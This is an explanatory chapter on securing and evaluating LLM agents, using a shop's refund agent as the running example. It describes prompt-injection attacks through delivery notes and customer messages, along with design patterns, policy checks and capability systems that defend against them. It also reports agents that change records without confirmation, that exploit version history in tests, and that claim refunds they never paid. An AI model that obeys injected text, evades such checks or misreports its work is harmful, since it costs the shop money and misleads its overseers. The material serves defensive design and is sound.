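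Software can find some contradictions before the agent runs. *MANTRA* (2026) converts a written manual and the tools' schemas into tests that a program can check, and looks for inconsistencies before accepting each test. For the kettle that arrived late and broken, the shop still has to decide which playbook takes priority, and should write the answer into both descriptions.

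## Enforcing limits outside the model

Most of the refund playbook is advice to the model, but the harness enforces the condition for payment. The harness also needs to enforce the shop's rule that an employee must approve any refund above €200.

### Forbidding, hiding and preventing

A rule in the prompt only influences the model's choice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent breaks such rules on τ²-bench. The agent, running on Gemma 4 26B, had the company's policy in its prompt, yet 30.8% of the calls that changed a record broke the policy in the retail tasks, and 66.3% did in the airline tasks. Usually, the agent made a change without the customer's confirmation. These figures assume that each change needs a separate confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates are 13.6% and 36.8%.

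Hiding a tool from the model doesn't block it if the harness still accepts calls to it. Making a payment impossible requires a component between the model and the money that rejects it.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared a warning in the prompt with a software check that allowed only the calls the user's task needed. It tested both on two small Qwen2.5 models that read text with planted instructions. The warning reduced the share of cases in which the models obeyed those instructions from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger one. With the check, the models still requested the planted action in 64% and 84% of cases, but the check let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%.

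### Least privilege and capabilities

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principles behind such checks in 1975. Least privilege means that a program has only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access, and economy of mechanism means that the protection is simple enough to verify. A programmer can verify a short function that compares an amount with €200, but nobody can verify in the same way that a language model will always apply that limit.

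Capability-based access is one way to grant narrow permissions. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and what the holder may do with it. When a customer logs in and reports a broken kettle, the shop's software could issue a capability for one refund of up to €35 on order R-048213. The payment service would then refuse a refund on any other order.

With the shop's general key, by contrast, the agent can refund every order, and only the model's judgement stops it from refunding the wrong one. This creates what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a customer could persuade the agent to refund a stranger's order, which the customer has no right to do.

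CaMeL, a system from 2025, attaches capabilities to data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and that a policy checks these records before every tool call. A policy could let the agent send a customer's address to the courier but not to another customer.

### Five places for a €200 limit

Suppose a customer wants €350 back for a coffee machine. The shop can limit the refund in five places:

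| Place | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Argument check | Rejects any single amount above €200 | Two refunds of €175 for the same machine |
| Policy check on each call | Adds up all refunds for the order | Payments that don't pass through the check |
| Human approval | Lets an employee decide on the €350 | Anything the employee overlooks |
| Credential | Makes the payment service refuse large refunds made with the agent's key | Whether a smaller refund is justified |
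| Sandbox | Lets the agent's code connect only to the refund service | Any wrong request that this service accepts |

A policy check can consider more than a call's arguments. The one in *LivePI* (2026) also uses the estimated cost and whether the session has read untrusted data. A policy's wording matters when a fact is missing. In Yu and colleagues' system, a prohibition lets the call through if the software can't establish the forbidden fact, while a precondition blocks the call until the software establishes the required one. The shop should therefore write "pay only if the order's total refunds are known and stay within €200", not "don't pay if the order's total refunds exceed €200".

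Checks that fit the task more closely also stop many more harmful calls. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 33 variants of harmful calls through four checks. A list of permitted tools would have let through 27, simple argument checks 18, stricter argument checks 6, and capabilities for the specific task only 1.

A second model can check the agent's actions in place of fixed rules. In the system described in *No Action Without a NOD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 reviews each call that would change a record and approves it, sends it back or blocks it. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, success on τ²-bench's shop tasks rose from 42.6% to 58.8%, partly because the system also keeps a record of the task's progress. The share of executed changes that were correct rose from 78.5% to 89.1%. A model can judge whether a change fits what the customer meant. But about one executed change in nine was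 still wrong, so the shop shouldn't rely on a model to enforce a fixed numerical limit.

Employees make mistakes too, especially if they have to approve many requests. If an employee catches 90% of improper requests and each decision is independent, an agent that makes ten improper requests has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one approved. A cap of three requests per conversation reduces that chance to 27%.

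In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review without a software check failed completely against a model that repeatedly asked for approval. Adding human review of the most serious actions to the task-specific software check did not help, because the software had already blocked the harmful ones. Review did help with less serious actions that the software permitted. The simulation relied on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so its results show where review could help, but not how well real employees would do.

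For the coffee machine, the employee should approve, from an account the agent can't use, one payment of €350 on one order. The approval creates a capability that expires after one attempt, and the payment service accepts the larger amount only with that capability.

### Prompt injection and six design patterns

A prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in the text a model processes, to make the model depart from its intended behaviour. A courier's delivery note might contain a sentence telling the agent to refund the whole order. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that a model may obey such text. Once an agent has read untrusted input, they argue, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this:

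| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never reads the results | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's message |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
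| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads outside data | Change the text the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, and the program then handles the outside data | Change the data the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect the request the model made earlier |

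### The action selector

With this pattern, the refund agent would work as follows:

1. The customer writes that the kettle arrived broken.
2. The model chooses `request_refund` from a fixed list and fills in the order number.
3. Ordinary code confirms that the order belongs to the customer, checks eligibility and the €200 limit, and pays or refuses.
4. The code sends the customer a prepared reply. The model never receives the result.

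An instruction in the delivery note has no effect, because the model never reads the note. A customer's message can still lead the model to choose the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for any customer to trigger.

The agent can no longer respond to what it finds. It can't notice that the courier recorded the wrong address, or explain an unusual refusal in its own words. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a furniture shop's chatbot, the software compares each message with a list of expected requests and blocks legitimate requests that the developers didn't foresee.

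### Plan-then-execute

This pattern lets the agent use the results of its tool calls, but not to choose its next action. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model plans two calls before it opens the calendar. One reads today's entries, and the other sends an email to John's address, with the text to be filled in after the entries are read. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

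The model would have to commit to `issue_refund` before it knew whether the order was eligible, as a traditional HTN planner would. The tool's code could still reject the refund, or the agent could write a program that issues it only if the order is eligible, which is the code-then-execute pattern.

Choosing an agent's tools in advance may not be enough if outside data can still determine their arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that plans only to find and move files. A prompt injection could still make it move private files to a public drive.

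Plan-then-execute also doesn't protect the shop against injections in the user's own message. Users have little reason to deceive their own email assistant, but a customer may gain money by deceiving a refund agent. The shop should therefore base the agent's permissions on its refund policy and the customer's account, never on the customer's request alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, supporting this advice with ten worked cases rather than measurements.

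### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, tested a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and it adapts the rules during the task:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the rules allow only a search for that email.
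2. The agent finds the list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack. The language model proposes rules that also allow the agent to read emails and post on Slack.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, determines whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't.
4. If they do, the change needs approval. If they only remove permissions, it takes effect immediately.

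If P is the current set of rules, P′ the proposed one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the software accepts a change without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An injection may fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't widen the agent's permissions unless someone approves the change. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

AgentDojo tests agents with prompt injections in banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi, He and their colleagues report that the agents remained about as good at their normal tasks. These results assume a careless user who approves every change to the rules. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the initial rules never changed, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the changes.

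### A later comparison and its costs

Yu and colleagues ran Progent again on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with Gemma 4 26B, and compared it with their own system, NOMOS:

| Protection | Successful attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Most attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". These requests didn't name an account, so rules based on them couldn't specify the right one. NOMOS takes its rules from a written policy, which here allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. This stopped those attacks, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in the bill.

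The two systems' results on the normal tasks did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and there were just 16 of these tasks. Yu and colleagues also wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after trial runs on normal tasks, which may have favoured NOMOS.

τ²-bench is a fairer test in this respect, because it comes with its own policies:

| Company | Changes that broke the policy | Tasks completed |
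|---|---|---|
| Shop | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |

Neither change in task success was statistically significant, but the airline agent became more consistent, with pass^4 rising from 21.2% to 34.4%. It also made a third as many changes as before. At the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two policy clauses that NOMOS had no rule for.

Limits outside the model reduce success on normal tasks most when those tasks look like attacks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the agent legitimately has to act on names or addresses that it finds while reading, and NOMOS lowered success on normal tasks by as much as 76 percentage points. CaMeL's losses ranged from 3 to 32 points, depending on the model.

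Rules can also be wrong. A language model turned the instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Yu and colleagues' software compared the draft rules with the tools' definitions and found structural faults in 37% of the rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. The refund shop should run the same check before it enforces any rule that a model has written.

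### Limits on tools or on credentials

Bechard and colleagues, whose terminal agent did well on business platforms, argue that designers should limit the agent's credentials and environment rather than its commands. A list of permitted shell commands restricts little if one of them can send any request to the platform. They recommend an account with a narrow role, read-only credentials for lookups, and a container that can connect only to the platform. A separate program, called a proxy, would hold the secret key, add it to outgoing requests, and log or reject them.

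The paper acknowledges that typed tools make it easier to control permissions and audit an agent's actions. But a narrow catalogue of tools did not always confine the paper's own agent. The paper did not test its recommendation against attacks, and in its experiments the agent could read its own credentials.

The case for limits on tools is that software can check a typed call directly. To apply Progent's rules to an agent with a shell, *INFUSE* (2026) first had to break each command into parts that the rules could check. Credentials are also too coarse for many rules. A payment service can refuse a refund above €200, but it doesn't have the courier's delivery records.

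The two positions are closer than they seem, because a proxy that checks the amount in each request is also checking policy, at a point that every request has to pass. The shop should enforce the €200 limit in the payment service, where it applies equally to tools, scripts and any shell the agent might get later. Conditions that depend on the order can stay in the tools' code.

The analysts' agent has a shell, so its credential and sandbox have to enforce nearly all the limits on its actions. The shop therefore gives it a read-only account.

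## Testing a restriction and deciding when to remove it

The refund agent now has typed tools, a condition on payments, playbooks and a €200 limit. The shop had a reason for each of these, but it can only find out how much a restriction helps or hurts by running the agent with and without it. It should repeat the test when it changes models, because a restriction that helped one model may make the next one perform worse.

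### A fair comparison

The two versions of the agent should differ in only one restriction. They need the same model, tasks, turn limits and prompts, except for any prompt text that belongs to the restriction, which should change with it. A model may keep trying to call a missing tool if the prompt still mentions it, so *SHARP* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to remove unnecessary parts of a harness, treats a tool and its instructions as one part.

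Hardware can affect the result too. Anthropic found that five times as much memory raised an agent's scores on SWE-bench by 1.54 percentage points. It also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The shop can reduce this problem by alternating runs of the two versions.

Each run should start from a fresh copy of the shop's database, because a refund left over from one run would make the order ineligible in the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history of earlier attempts. The guide also recommends testing cases where the agent should not act, since an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score if every test request deserved a refund.

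The shop should separately count the requests that the smaller action set cannot complete, as Bechard and colleagues did for ServiceNow. Supplying a missing operation requires a new tool, but if the agent chooses the wrong existing tool, a better description or a shorter list of tools may help.

A team deciding whether to remove a restriction should keep some requests aside for a final test. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing an exit gate from an agent with a small model did not lower its score on the tasks used for development, but lowered it by 0.077 on new tasks. The share of runs on new tasks that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

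### What to measure

Success should depend on the shop's records after the run, because an agent can report a refund that it never paid. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as successful only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. This catches a duplicate refund as well as a missing one.

A weaker check would miss the second refund. In the ServiceNow test by Bechard and colleagues, one agent passed after creating two problem reports when the task required only one. Even an exact comparison of databases can miss a premature call. In τ-bench, an agent can pass after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. The shop therefore needs to use its logs to count wrong calls, premature calls and unrequested changes.

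A test should not require one exact sequence of calls, because agents often find valid solutions that the test's author did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991. After researchers fixed such grading faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

The cost should include failed runs. If one version costs 3 cents per run and succeeds 90% of the time, each success costs 3.3 cents. A version that costs 2 cents per run but succeeds half the time is more expensive, at 4 cents per success.

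### Consistency and pass^k

A customer contacts the shop once and expects the refund to work. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance of success in all of k attempts, to measure this kind of reliability. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The score for the whole test is the average over its tasks.

If the agent succeeds in eight of ten runs of the kettle request, its success rate is 80%. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, C(8, 5) = 56 contain only successes, so pass^5 is 56/252, or about 22%. Calculating 0.8^5 instead would give 33%. That shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average, because a few extra successes by chance raise the result more than the same number of extra failures lower it.

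Two agents with the same success rate can differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^5 of 80%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 33%. The first agent is easier to manage because the shop can have an employee handle the tasks that the agent always fails.

The similar-looking measure pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. Brooker (2026) uses a twenty-sided die to show how much it can overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds on only one attempt in 20 has a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. The measure suits a programmer who can try many solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but it doesn't suit an agent that issues refunds.

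### How many tasks a test needs

If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% success on 330 tasks, that is √(0.16/330), or 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 points either way. A difference of two or three points between two versions could easily be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to

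n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference in scores. If each version gets its own group of tasks and succeeds about 80% of the time, v is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Detecting a five-point difference then takes 7.84 × 0.32/0.05², or roughly 1,000 tasks in each group.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because a hard task lowers both scores and the effect cancels out. With one run per task, v is then roughly the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results. If that share is 15%, the test needs about 470 tasks, or 940 runs instead of 2,000.

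Running each task several times also helps, up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs would reduce it only slightly further, because they cannot remove the variation between tasks. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, is a bad way to reduce noise, because the shop would then be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one its customers get.

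A set of similar tasks provides less information than the formula assumes. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. Forty requests about the same broken kettle likewise provide much less information than 40 different requests.

Much smaller tests can detect large effects. The 40-point gap between the terminal and the curated tools would be detectable with about 20 tasks per group. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

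### Finding parts to remove

An agent may have dozens of restrictions and aids, too many to test in every combination. Gao and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. They switch off one part at a time and run each reduced version on the same development tasks, usually 50.
2. For each task, they compare the result with the median of all the reduced versions. A paired statistical test then shows whether removing the part lowers success or uses more tokens.
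3. They protect the parts whose removal clearly lowers success. They remove the others in groups, starting with those that do least to keep token use down.
4. They run the resulting versions on new tasks, three times each, and count the tokens of failed runs.

OpenHands is a general-purpose harness with 27 parts. On a set of research questions, removing 24 of them raised its success rate from 29.44% to 35%, but removing all 27 cut it to 14.44%. The first two percentages match 53 and 63 successes in 180 runs, a gain of only ten runs. The version that reached 35% was also the best of several reduced versions, so its score may be partly luck. The result is better evidence that most of the parts were unnecessary than that removing them helped.

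PaperQA2, a harness for answering questions about scientific papers, was an exception to this pattern. It did best with all its parts, and one reduced version used more tokens than the original. A part that seems wasteful may save work elsewhere, for instance by signaling when the agent should stop.

### The Bitter Lesson

Restrictions may also lose their value as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that building human knowledge of a field into programs helps in the short term, but that progress later levels off and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. In Sutton's account, breakthroughs then come from search and learning, which keep improving as computation gets cheaper. For example, many chess researchers had been trying to encode a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 was based on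 massive search. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

A restriction often contains a designer's knowledge of how to do a task, which a better model may no longer need. Bechard and colleagues saw one form of structure lose its value like this. Adding a separate planning agent raised the terminal agent's success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.7% to 74.8%, but with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 only from 78.7% to 78.8%. It cost more with both. (The gain with Sonnet could itself be chance.)

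*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested the argument on machine-learning competitions, with equal time and hardware. Letting strong models read files and run code themselves brought by far the largest gain. After that, no search procedure or team of agents improved the results significantly. The paper's own simple agent, which works in one long session, matched or beat four elaborate harnesses with every strong model. The confidence intervals don't rule out modest effects, though. The largest gap between two search procedures was 2.71 points, with an interval from −1.44 to +6.60.

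### Rebuilding an agent with little more than bash

In *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (2026), the developer Philipp Schmid describes rebuilding an agent from scratch every few months to see what can be removed. In the latest version, Schmid removed every tool except bash and a viewer for images and other media. On the same programming tasks, this version did as well as or better than one with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files.

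A few months earlier, Schmid had recommended such tools because a careless shell command could flood the context, return an obscure error or damage a file through wrong quotation marks. Newer models write much better commands. In one of Schmid's examples, a script renames a variable across four files. It first counts every passage it will replace and stops before changing anything if a count is wrong. Otherwise, it makes all the edits and runs the tests.

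Schmid gives no success rates or number of tasks, so the account shows that a mostly bare shell can work, but not how much it helps. Much of the old structure moved into the harness, which shortens long results, reports errors and controls access to files, networks and destructive actions. Schmid still recommends a dedicated tool where it does a job better, such as a browser tool that clicks, waits for the page and returns a screenshot in one call. The aim is "a smaller interface with a larger action space", which is better suited to a programmer's sandbox than to a shop's payment system.

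### Reasons to keep a restriction

A restriction can be worth keeping even when it no longer raises the success rate. Small typed tools made programming agents more consistent. On business platforms, agents with a single `api_call` tool were as accurate as agents with a terminal and cost much less to run.

Restrictions can also help weaker models, which a company may choose because they are cheap or because it can run them itself. Brilliantov and colleagues found that with Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in their comparison, one elaborate harness did slightly better than the simple agent, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Strong models may still benefit from guidance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the procedures a developer supplies still matter with GPT-5.6 Sol. A small "stop-and-report" change raised average scores on two sets of puzzles but had mixed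 effects on command-line tasks.

Sutton's examples concern how well a program performs, but many of the shop's limits have a different purpose. The refund agent may be able to pay €350 correctly, but the shop wants an employee to decide, and a better model does not remove that reason for the limit.

Safety limits also guard against events too rare to show up in an ordinary test, such as sending the customer list to a stranger. Old requests contain few attempts to exploit weaknesses that appeared after the customers wrote them. The shop should therefore record the purpose of each restriction. If a restriction makes up for a lack of skill, the shop can remove it once a test shows that the model no longer needs it. Before removing a safety limit, the shop needs another control that keeps the possible loss just as small.

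### Testing two of the refund agent's restrictions

Suppose the shop first ran its agent on a weaker model, which sometimes refunded the wrong item when a customer complained about several. The shop then had the harness pass all such requests to an employee. The shop now has a better model and wants to test this rule, along with the condition that blocks `issue_refund` without a positive eligibility check.

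It collects 400 varied requests that nobody used while designing the agent. Three versions of the agent attempt each request five times in a test copy of the shop, which makes 2,000 runs per version. One version has both restrictions, and each of the others lacks one:

| Measure | Both restrictions | Several items allowed | No payment condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it cannot complete by design | 40 | 0 | 40 |
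| Success on the other 360 requests | 92.0% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| Success on all 400 requests | 82.8% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| pass^5 on all 400 requests | 70.0% | 74.5% | 70.0% |
| Model cost per run, failures included | 4.0 cents | 4.6 cents | 3.9 cents |
| Payments for the wrong item or amount | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Payments without a positive check | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other unrequested changes | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Allowing several items adds 158 completed runs. Each request that the agent doesn't complete takes €4 of an employee's time, so the change saves an average of 31.6 cents per request. The six additional wrong payments average €25, which costs 7.5 cents per request, and the model costs 0.6 cents more. The shop's net gain is about 23.5 cents per request.

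Six wrong payments are too few to give a reliable rate, so the shop also considers a worse case. With 16 wrong payments instead of eight, it would still gain 13.5 cents. The €200 limit and the check against the price paid still apply, so no single mistake can be very expensive. On the 360 requests that both versions can handle, the paired difference is −0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to +1.3. The new model handles these requests about as well without the rule, and the shop removes it.

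Dropping the payment condition adds only six completed runs, a difference that could be chance and would save 1.2 cents per request. It also allows four payments without a positive check, which average €40 and cost 8 cents per request. The shop therefore keeps the condition. It would have little reason to drop it even if the test had shown no such payments, because the condition costs almost nothing and protects against customers who learn to talk the agent into paying.

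The shop first turns off the rule about several items for one in ten conversations and compares the rate of wrong payments with the rate in the rest. It keeps the 400 requests to rerun when it next changes models. If it switches to a cheaper model, the results will show whether the rule should come back.
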